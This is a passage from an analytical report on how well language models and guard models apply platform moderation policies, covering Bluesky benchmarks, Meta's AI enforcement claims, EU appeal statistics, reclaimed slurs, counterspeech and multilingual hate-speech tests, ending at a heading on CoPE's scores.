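A violation in this test is a post that needs a label. Bluesky allows consensual adult content, for example, as long as it is labeled, so a missed violation often means that a post lacks a warning, not that it should have been removed. The annotators and the models saw each post without the surrounding conversation or any linked pages. The test would therefore count a reply that looks rude in isolation as a violation, even if it was banter between friends.

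The researchers tested ten models with publicly available weights, along with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, whose makers have since released stronger models.

### Random posts in counts

With the full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. The paper describes this as nearly triple, but the underlying counts show more mixed results.

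Those counts are inferred from the published scores, because the paper gives the share of violating posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another. The scores fit 24 violations among 988 posts, so a dozen posts apparently dropped out between labelling and scoring.

| System | Violations caught, of 24 | Allowed posts flagged | Posts misjudged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 21 | 0.60 |
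| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 30 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 28 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 41 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 3 | 0 | 21 | 0.22 |

Gemini and Bluesky's system each misjudged 21 posts, or 2.1%. Gemini caught 13 more violations but wrongly flagged 13 more allowed posts. The other three models made more mistakes than Bluesky's system, and GPT-5.6 made nearly twice as many. The models compare better with Bluesky's system on F1 because F1 does not count the hundreds of allowed posts that a system correctly leaves unflagged.

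If a flag only puts a warning over a picture, the 13 violations that Gemini's extra flags caught probably justify the 13 unnecessary warnings, but they may not justify 13 unnecessary account suspensions.

Bluesky's system seems cautious by design. Its software assigns six of the nine labels, and only when a score from Hive passes a high threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm. People assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and they presumably see only a small part of what users post.

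With so few violations, the recall estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.82 for Gemini and about 0.04 to 0.31 for Bluesky's system. Gemini's lead over Bluesky's system is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-violation gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 easily could be.

The missing posts may also have lowered Bluesky's F1 score. The paper reports that Bluesky had labelled 0.6% of all 1,000 random posts, or six, but the scores imply only three. If the other three were correct labels on posts that later dropped out, Bluesky's F1 on all 1,000 would be 0.36.

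The reference labels add further doubt. The two annotators initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than were finally labeled violations. In each disagreement one annotator's verdict differed from the final label, so on average an annotator's first verdict was wrong by that standard on about 1.6% of posts, not far below Gemini's 2.1%. The 1.6% understates the annotators' errors, because a mistake they both made became the reference label. On ordinary traffic, the best model seems to have been only slightly less reliable than a careful person.

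### Posts that resemble moderated ones

The near-moderated group is harder. To build it, the researchers used a model to represent the text and images of 40 million posts as lists of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists. For each moderated post, they picked the most similar post that Bluesky had not labelled.

Applying the published precision and recall to 1,000 such posts, of which 346 violate the policy, gives these approximate counts:

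| Model | Violations missed | Allowed posts flagged | Share misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45 | 75 | 12% |
| Gemma 4 | 42 | 101 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48 | 116 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 | 55 | 113 | 17% |

The annotators disagreed on 120 posts in this group, so an annotator's first verdict differed from the final label about 6% of the time. The models were wrong two to three times as often, though this measure is generous to the annotators.

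These posts only approximate borderline items. Two explicit photographs can look very similar and both plainly violate the policy, even if Bluesky's software missed one of them. A mild insult and a vicious one may use quite different words and still fall on either side of the line. The group therefore mixes close calls with obvious cases, and a model's error rate on real borderline items could well be higher than 12 to 17%.

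The researchers looked for posts that Bluesky's system might have missed, and 34.6% of the posts they found were violations. The figure is therefore not the share of all violations that Bluesky misses.

### The group of moderated posts

All four models had an F1 of 0.92 on moderated posts. More than four fifths of those posts violate the policy, so a program that flagged every one would have scored 0.91.

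The annotators judged 16% of the moderated posts harmless. Gemini flagged about two thirds of these, and the other models flagged between two thirds and three quarters. The models and Bluesky's system may both flag too much. Alternatively, the annotators may have been too lenient, since Bluesky wrote the policy and had decided that these posts needed labels. But Hive's software made many of those decisions, so they aren't an authoritative guide to what Bluesky meant.

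### How rare violations change the picture

Gemini's error rates vary enormously between the groups:

| Group | Share that violates | Violations missed | Allowed posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | – | 0% |
| Random | 2.4% | 33% | 1.3% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 13% | 11.5% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 3% | about 68% |

Two effects can keep a score on one group of posts from applying to another. The first is the base rate of violations. Suppose a platform applied Gemini's error rates on near-moderated posts (13% of violations missed and 11.5% of allowed posts flagged) to 10,000 posts.

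| | 35% violate | 1% violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 3,045 | 87 |
| Violations missed | 455 | 13 |
| Allowed posts flagged | 748 | 1,139 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

When violations become rare, the share of posts misjudged falls only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.5%, but 13 of every 14 flags are wrong. A platform that removed posts based on those flags would mostly punish people who had followed the rules.

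The other effect is that ordinary posts are easier to judge. Most random posts are nothing like a violation, and Gemini wrongly flagged only 1.3% of the allowed ones. At a base rate of 1%, its error rates on random posts would give a precision of about 0.33, still poor but far better than 0.07. To work out its own precision, a platform has to label a random sample of its own traffic, because a test of only hard or only easy cases can't provide that figure. The sample has to be large, since 1,000 posts will contain only a couple of dozen violations.

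### What the rules added

Majumdar and colleagues gave the models four versions of Bluesky's policy. The shortest, at 242 words, had only the label definitions. The others added the reasons behind the rules, the detailed rules, or both. The detailed rules raised every model's F1 on random posts, by as much as 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts flagged. The reasons helped some models, especially the Qwen family, but had a smaller effect.

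These gains came from changing few verdicts. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict across all four versions on 95% of random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. But Gemma 4's verdict still varied on about 49 of the 988 posts, twice the number of violations.

The researchers had to assemble detailed rules because some of Bluesky's own are unpublished. For the automated labels, they had Claude Sonnet draft policy points from Hive's documentation. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, they added short notes based on Bluesky's transparency report. One note allows crude language aimed at a situation or an object rather than a person, and another allows hyperbole and dark humour with no clear threatening intent. The annotators had written their own decision rules for such cases, so some of the remaining errors may come from differences between these two unofficial versions of the policy.

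A more detailed policy can also give a model grounds for either verdict. Gemma 4 labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, quoting the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen3.5 passed it as a political opinion, quoting the rule that allows vigorous debate. The two annotators who reviewed the disagreements preferred the same decision on only 40% of the moderated posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe.

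### Past decisions instead of rules

A platform could also show a model earlier cases and let it infer the rule. The researchers tried this with ten past Bluesky decisions per label and ten safe posts, keeping the short label definitions in the prompt. Choosing typical examples, meaning the posts closest to the average for each label, worked best.

Gemini scored 0.59 with typical examples and 0.60 with the full policy. With the examples, Gemma 4 caught 22 of the 24 violations instead of 16, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31 and its F1 from 0.52 to 0.47. The Qwen models also did worse with examples.

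Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review led to far more false positives. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Wrong flags for rudeness more than doubled.

The experiment's design probably explains much of this. Every example of an allowed post came from a verified organisation, such as a university, and announcements from such accounts don't show a model where rudeness begins. For a harmless complaint, the most similar rude examples were presumably complaints that Bluesky had labelled, and the prompt included no complaints that Bluesky had allowed. The examples were also imperfect, because the annotators disagreed with about one in six of Bluesky's labels. A fairer test would pair each violation with a similar post that the platform had allowed,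 and would include the detailed rules.

In 27 cases, Gemma 4 passed a moderated post when given the full policy but flagged it when given typical examples. The annotators agreed with the policy-based verdict in 22 of them. One post that Gemma 4 flagged when given the examples was "Performative horseshit", which the annotators considered safe.

Examples are also expensive, particularly when they contain images:

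| | Full policy | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, all 4,000 posts | $41 | $113 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, all 4,000 posts | $63 | $2,001 |
| Gemma 4, posts per minute | 49 | 10 |

The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from ten months of 2025. Even with the cheaper method, giving Gemini the full policy at about one cent per post, checking them all would have cost around $12 million. Gemma 4 can run on a platform's own hardware, and roughly 50 machines running continuously at 49 posts a minute each could have kept up with the average flow. A smaller platform would have reason to check only some posts this way and leave the rest to a faster method.

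Gemini's provider also blocked some requests before the model read them. It blocked at most 0.7% of moderated posts with the written policy but up to 11.4% with examples, perhaps because the examples were themselves explicit. A platform that relied on the service would need another way to handle the blocked posts, which are the ones that most need review.

### Safety models on the same posts

Two models built for safety work did worse on Bluesky's posts than general-purpose models, although they should have done better if general-purpose models lack something that special training supplies. The two were Llama Guard 4, a fixed-category guard model from Meta, and Shieldstral, a small policy-reading model. Majumdar and colleagues compared each with a general-purpose model from the same family. The counts are again calculated from the scores on random posts.

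| Model | Policy in the prompt | Violations caught, of 24 | Allowed posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 10 | 104 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 21 | 75 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard scored well below its base model, Llama 4 Scout, when both were given Bluesky's policy (0.24 against 0.44). The paper's summary reports a wider gap, 0.14 against 0.44, because it uses Llama Guard's score with its own categories, which were never meant to match Bluesky's labels. Llama Guard often failed to flag targeted insults even when the policy in its prompt defined them as rude.

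These results are good evidence that a fixed-category guard model is a poor substitute for a general-purpose model on a social network. They are weaker evidence that the special training caused the poor performance, because the models also differ in size and purpose. Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than Llama 4 Scout, and Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, is an eighth the size of the Mistral model. Both guard models were also built mainly to screen conversations with AI systems.

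Shieldstral was also at a disadvantage because it answered ten separate questions about each post, one per label, and a single "yes" was enough to flag the post. It flagged about a third of all allowed posts, which is the rate to expect if it gave a wrong "yes" to 4% of these questions, independently. A higher threshold for each answer might have removed many of those errors, but the researchers used the default.

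### Meta's shift to AI enforcement

Bluesky is small, and the largest change in moderation is happening at Meta. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that, by June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta has cut its moderation staff for the European Union from about 7,700 to about 5,900 since March.

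Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only after it has consistently beaten the current methods. People still make the final decision on some matters, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

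Meta's broader claim is that its model makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finds 10% more violations, but it doesn't define "mistakes". If the word means wrongful removals, the improvement is modest. If human reviewers removed 100 posts, 90 of them correctly, the model would make 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrong ones. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%.

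If "mistakes" covers errors of every kind, the average could show an improvement even if the model did worse on borderline posts. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 40 on clear posts and 60 on borderline ones. A model that made 15 on clear posts and 72 on borderline ones would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 20% more on borderline posts.

The employees who told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems miss nuance describe something like that second case. Harrison Dupré reports that one of them called the change a mess and had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams before discovering that they no longer existed. Employees also said that wrongly moderated users now find it harder to get a decision corrected, and one argued that human reviewers are essential for nuanced decisions. The employees work close to the problem, but they gave no error counts, and people who handle complaints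 see failures far more often than successes. Some of the problems they describe, such as the difficulty of reaching anyone who can help, come from staff cuts and would exist however accurate the models were.

Two public automation failures in autumn 2026 are not evidence of language models misreading content policies. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity and then its network security systems. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into one calling him "future president".

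### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta publishes one relevant measure, the percentage of removals that were correct, which it calls enforcement precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Wrongful removals came to less than 0.1% of everything users posted, but users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of each hundred billion is 100 million.

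By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The new models may have contributed to the rise in Instagram's precision, but removing fewer doubtful posts would also have raised it. The report's overview gives no recall figure that could distinguish between these explanations.

Meta credits language models with one improvement in finding violations. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, meaning how much of it remains on the platform, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. However, measured prevalence can also change when reviewers label samples differently. In late 2025, Meta attributed several apparent increases largely to changes in how it trained reviewers.

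Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company has begun using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model and the enforcing model miss the same violations, those violations will not appear in the statistics. People would need to keep labelling part of the sample to detect them.

Meta's announcements and enforcement overview don't give the error rates behind the 13% and 10% figures, the size or composition of the test samples, or separate results for borderline posts and for individual languages. Meta says every model must meet specific accuracy benchmarks but does not state them. The published precision figures combine decisions by people, older software and language models. An outsider therefore can't check whether the new systems are better than the reviewers they replace, or where they are worse.

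### Decisions reversed on appeal

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can appeal a moderation decision through the platform's own complaints system. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions this way and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

A reversal rate can overstate the error rate because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform will receive 65,000 appeals. A perfect review would reverse 20,000 of them, or 31%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The European figure is therefore compatible with Meta's claim that about nine removals in ten are correct. Complaints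 about removals also can't be used to measure how many violations a platform missed.

The share of moderation decisions reversed on appeal differs widely between services. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the official reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 3,488 user appeals and rejected 3,935, a reversal rate of 47% excluding duplicates. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are better, that its reviewers are more reluctant to overturn them, or that more of its users file hopeless complaints. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

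Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. Maynard calculates that across all the very large platforms, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of the year went against the platform. Many of these rulings were made without assessing the post. Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default when a platform fails to send the disputed content, which happens in a large number of cases, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

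## Errors on reclaimed slurs, quotation and languages other than English

A post can contain words that usually break a policy and still comply with it. Policy B removes insults based on a protected trait. Suppose one player in the game with this policy greets gay friends with a slur for gay people, as the whole group does. Another complains in the chat that an opponent used the slur against them, and quotes it. A third types a swear word that sounds vicious in translation but is mild where the player lives. None of these messages insults anyone based on a protected trait, so all three comply with the policy.

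The verdict on the greeting depends on whether the writer belongs to the group that the slur targets. A model usually receives only the text, and even the platform may not know the writer's group. The verdict on the complaint depends on the writer's attitude to the quoted words. The sentence itself often makes this clear, but a bare quotation may make sense only with the rest of the conversation. The verdict on the swear word depends on its local meaning, which the model must have learned in training because neither the post nor the policy normally explains it.

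### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of a targeted group reclaim a slur by using it among themselves to express pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether models can tell such uses from derogatory ones in 300 English texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word for Black people, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each text.

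Chance and Chang expected general-purpose models to do better than systems built for moderation because they hypothesized that specialized training makes a model worse at nuance. They paired four systems of each kind and added Perspective as a baseline. The general-purpose models all date from 2024 or earlier. F1 here is calculated with "reclaimed" as the positive class.

| General-purpose model | Moderation system | Higher F1 |
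|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | GPT-4o, marginally |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3, by 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma | ShieldGemma |
| WildLlama 7B | WildGuard | WildLlama |

Each side won two of the four comparisons, and two were nearly ties, so the results do not support the expectation. The comparison between GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation may mean very little, because the paper describes Omni-Moderation as a service that returns scores but also reports written labels and reasons from it.

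All the systems agreed poorly with the annotators' majority view, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30 pooled over the three slurs. About 59% of the texts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every text as reclaimed would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a more detailed prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text as harmful, so a platform that used it on posts would silence all of this speech. However, WildGuard was built to screen requests to AI systems, so this result is a poor guide to how well it does its intended job.

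The labels themselves are not very reliable, because the annotators often disagreed. The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. In interviews, annotators attributed some of their disagreement to personal history.

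The models also agreed best with the annotators on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was below zero. Chance and Chang take this as a sign that moderation systems serve Black users worst. That may be true, but when annotators barely agree with one another, their majority vote is close to arbitrary and no model could match it well. With 100 texts, a kappa slightly below zero is also hard to distinguish from chance agreement.

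The labels also have no category for quotation. Annotators chose between two kinds of reclamation and "neither", which the study counts as derogatory. A post that recalls hearing the slur shouted in the street expresses neither pride nor friendship, so it would probably be labelled "derogatory", and a model that classified it as not hateful would be marked wrong.

### What the longer prompt changed

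The annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group. The models' first prompt gave no information about the writer, so the models lacked the assumption behind the reference labels. A second prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use and instructed the models to make the same assumption.

F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildLlama. For every slur, more of Gemma 2's verdicts changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the judgement these cases need. The experiment introduced the definitions and the fact about the writer together, so it cannot separate their effects. A third prompt with only the fact would have shown how much of the gain came from it.

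They also argue that the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of *derogatory* verdicts on the n-word. But an explanation of why a use is "not reclamatory" also contains the word, and the paper's method of counting terms ignores negation, so this result is weak evidence that the models were reciting the definitions instead of applying them.

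### A misapplied rule or a rule that forbids the speech

The general-purpose models in this study had no platform policy to apply and only had to classify whether a use of a slur was reclaimed. Two of the moderation systems worked from written rules, and those two systems show why a wrongful removal can have two quite different causes.

Llama Guard 3's rule on hate covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". A friendly greeting between members of a group that uses a reclaimed slur does neither, so a model that flags it has misapplied the rule. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates and nearly always gave hate as the reason. Rewriting the rule may not help much, because it already permits this speech. A platform would need a better model, more information about the post, or a human reviewer.

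ShieldGemma's rule forbids racial slurs, among other things. A model that flags a friendly use of the n-word may be applying the rule correctly, and a more capable model would presumably flag it too. To allow such uses, the platform has to change the policy.

Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but a program that called every text reclaimed would have scored 0.74. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The amendment mostly made the model less likely to flag texts in general, including real abuse.

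The paper reports that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered at all, and argues that systems with hidden criteria are the hardest to correct. Llama Guard 3's result seems to reflect the experiment's set-up. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, changed its verdicts when Majumdar and colleagues put Bluesky's policy in the prompt.

An exception for reclaimed slurs is also hard to write. If it depends on who the writer is, the platform must either guess or ask users to disclose their race or sexuality, and some would lie. Knowing the writer's group would not settle every case, because people sometimes use these words to insult others in their own group. The annotators in Chance and colleagues' study were influenced by whether a use was derogatory and whether the writer aimed the slur at themselves. A rule could rely on those features instead, for example by allowing slurs that writers apply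 to themselves. A model could often apply this rule from the text alone, though it would also allow some posts by outsiders who pretend to belong to the group.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "The trash goes out on Monday" uses the word "trash", while "'Trash' has five letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turned this distinction into a test for moderation. It paired hateful statements with counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose them. One hateful statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the claim to trace it to medieval stereotypes.

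The test has two parts. In the first, a model classifies whether a text uses or mentions the hateful words. GPT-4 mislabeled 20% of the mentions as uses. In the second, the model labels the text as hate speech or not. The table gives the error rates for the second part.

| System | Counterspeech flagged as hate | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
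| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies defending Jews but only about 1% of those defending women or migrants. It also wrongly flagged 29% of replies that contained quotation marks, compared with 7% of the others. This second difference could easily be chance, since the rates fit just two errors among seven replies and six among 83, though one would expect it of a model that relies on surface words.

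A longer prompt with an explanation of the distinction, examples and an instruction to reason step by step helped a great deal. GPT-4 then flagged only 1.6% of the counterspeech, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. On a platform with equal numbers of each, the gain far outweighs the loss. Where hateful statements outnumber counterspeech by more than about three to one, the longer prompt would increase total errors, though a platform might still accept that to avoid punishing people who oppose hatred.

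This success contrasts with the mixed results on reclaimed slurs, probably because the text of a reply usually shows the writer's stance, while a one-line greeting containing a slur may not show who wrote it. The policy on replies is also simpler. In 2023, TikTok's harassment rules already exempted "non-harassing counter speech", so a model that removed an ordinary rebuttal under them would be misapplying them.

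### Scores of newer models

Many studies use HateCheck, a set of short English test sentences from 2021. Its definition of hate exempts counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, so a model that flags them is wrong by that definition. A fuller definition does not reliably help, at least with small models. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested definitions of varying detail on three small models, using HateCheck and two other collections. More detail reduced missed hate in some cases and mainly reduced wrongful flags in others, with no consistent effect across the models.

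Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They found that the services flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, the two exempted kinds of text, and missed hatred expressed in coded language.

The strongest recent models do very well on HateCheck as a whole. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave models the definition with its exemptions, and GPT-6 Sol scored a macro F1 of 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. HateCheck has 2,563 hateful and 1,165 allowed texts, so GPT-6 Sol's score implies about 77 errors. Even if all of them were false positives, it would have flagged only about 7% of the allowed texts.

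That strong result doesn't show that the problem is solved. The 77 errors could be concentrated in the few cases with quotations or reclaimed slurs. The test has also been public for five years, so newer models may have been trained on it. Its sentences are also much tidier than real posts.

A perfect score can also be misleading. For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in mixed Hindi and English, with the same slur against women in both. A leading language model labelled every item correctly, but it had helped to write the test, and they call the result an optimistic ceiling. The best of their simple classifiers got both sentences right in 82% of the slur pairs.

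Their main example shows that the distinction is hard to draw. "She was called [slur]" counts as misogynistic and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" does not, but the first sentence could come from a witness reporting abuse. The language model itself marked two such patterns, in which someone reports a slur without condemning it, as borderline.

### The same policy in other languages

Complaints about automated moderation in Arabic predate the use of language models for moderation. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, describes how documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed what had gone wrong with Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. Those algorithms predate current models, so the leak cannot show how well current models handle Arabic.

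*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer tests, comes close to holding the policy constant. It adapts HateCheck to Southeast Asia, using one definition of hate and a shared set of 655 sentence templates. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for three general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025.

| Language | o3 | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
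| Indonesian | 89.0 | 84.6 | 74.5 |
| Vietnamese | 87.6 | 79.8 | 77.3 |
| Tamil | 86.0 | 81.1 | 68.0 |
| Malay | 85.9 | 80.3 | 76.4 |
| Mandarin | 83.3 | 74.8 | 67.4 |
| Singlish (Singapore's local English) | 83.1 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Tagalog | 82.6 | 78.5 | 66.0 |
| Thai | 80.2 | 76.5 | 67.0 |

The choice of model matters at least as much as the language, since DeepSeek's best score is below o3's worst. The amount of available text can't fully explain the differences between languages, because all three models did worse in Mandarin than in Malay. The Mandarin and Singlish tests include disguised spellings that most of the others lack, which may be part of the reason.

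The scores probably overstate how well the models perform, since Ng and colleagues kept only sentences on which all three native speakers agreed. The test also leaves out reclaimed slurs, because the researchers found none in these languages. Speakers of English, Spanish and Italian reclaim slurs in different ways, according to *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes a system for detecting reclaimed slurs in tweets.

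An F1 score does not separate false positives from false negatives, but the results for some types of sentence give some indication of which errors the models made. Across the languages, models did worst on sentences that quote or refer to hatred in order to condemn it, and they also struggled with sentences that negate a hateful statement. All of these sentences are allowed, so the errors on them are false positives. Models were much more reliable on open threats and slurs.

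Other studies find that the balance of errors depends on the system:

- **Too many flags:** *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* compared verdicts with native speakers' labels, based on Twitter's own policy, in eight languages. GPT-5.1 caught most hateful tweets only at the cost of very low precision.
- **Too many misses:** *SingGuard* (2026) tested guard models on requests to AI systems in many languages. Several had high precision because they flagged too little outside English, and so missed many harmful requests.

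The Twitter result is not as bad as it sounds, because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. A model that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would have a precision of about 21%. Results were especially poor in non-European languages, which fits the complaint by Meta's employees about moderation outside English. But models did better in several other European languages than in English.

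Local meaning can mislead a model into flagging harmless text or missing harmful text. The Tagalog sentence "Tangina, ang hirap nun" opens with a contracted insult to someone's mother, but means roughly "Damn, that was hard." Even Ng and colleagues' paper presents it as an example of hateful profanity, although the sentence mentions no group. Dialects of English cause similar errors. Chance and Chang cite earlier research in which classifiers associated features of African American English with toxicity.

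Harmless-looking words can also hide an attack. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, submitted to Meta's Oversight Board in October 2026, describes a video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz with the caption "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and a model must know this to understand the caption. A platform can add such codes to its policy once it discovers them, but users can then invent new ones. CyberWell campaigns against antisemitism, and its submission gives examples rather than error rates.

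Some differences between countries come from the policy rather than the model. Ng and colleagues asked local experts which groups each country's test should protect, with national laws as a guide. Age is on the list for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, but not for Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. If "grandpa" counts as age-based abuse, "you play like trash, grandpa" is hate speech in the Thai test but allowed in the Indonesian one. Without the local list in its prompt, a model that understood both languages well could still give both messages the same verdict and be wrong in one country.

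## Training models to apply a policy they have not seen

Putting each country's list of protected groups in the prompt helps only if the model bases its verdict on that list, and ordinary training does little to teach it to do so. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 posts under Policy B, and a platform trains a model to reproduce the labels. Each post has one correct verdict, so the model can learn to get them all right from the posts alone. Adding the text of Policy B to every training example doesn't change this, because text that is the same in every example can't help predict which posts break the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common.

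Training on several policies isn't enough either if each policy comes with its own posts. A model trained on an insult policy only with game chat and a drugs policy only with shop listings can still ignore the text of both and use the type of post to work out which standard applies. If the same post appears under policies that require opposite verdicts, as in a policy flip test, the model has to use the policy text to get every verdict right.

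### Opposing policies for the same post

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE this way and call the method contradictory example training. Each training example consists of a policy, a post and the label the policy requires. The examples cover hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity (here meaning incivility towards other people in the conversation).

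For each area, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. They made a policy stricter by adding prohibitions and cutting exceptions, and more permissive by doing the reverse. In some areas they also made three to five smaller variations of each policy, for example by deleting one group from the list that a hate speech policy protects. An area could have 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same posts.

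The smaller variations are probably more valuable. If policies differed only in strictness, a model could rate posts on a single scale of harm and move its cut-off according to how severe the policy sounded. It could then change many verdicts correctly without working out what any rule covered. That approach fails when one group is deleted from a policy, because only the verdicts on posts about that group should change. The published scores don't separate the two kinds of variation, so we can't tell from them whether CoPE learned to read definitions or only to adjust its severity.

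### Labels from two wordings

Relabelling every post by hand under dozens of policies would have been very slow. Chakrabarti and colleagues used a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. The researchers draft a policy. Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and they lightly correct the result.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
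3. Where the two labels differ, a person decides which is the more faithful reading. Where they match, the label stands.
4. The researchers rewrite the policy to remove the ambiguities they have found, and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

This is an efficient way to find ambiguous wording, but it misses errors that GPT-4 makes under both wordings. If GPT-4 flags a permitted insult both times because it is offensive, the labels match, nobody checks them, and the wrong label enters the training data as correct. According to the paper, the method needs policies on which human raters agree with an F1 of at least 0.9. The stopping rule in step 4 instead measures how consistent one model's labels are, and a model whose labels did not depend on the policy at all would pass easily.

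The researchers also left out criteria that depend on a writer's intentions or on whether a claim is true. CoPE therefore got little training on cases like "you play like trash, grandpa", where the verdict under Policy B may depend on what the writer meant. All the training and test material was in English.

### CoPE's scores

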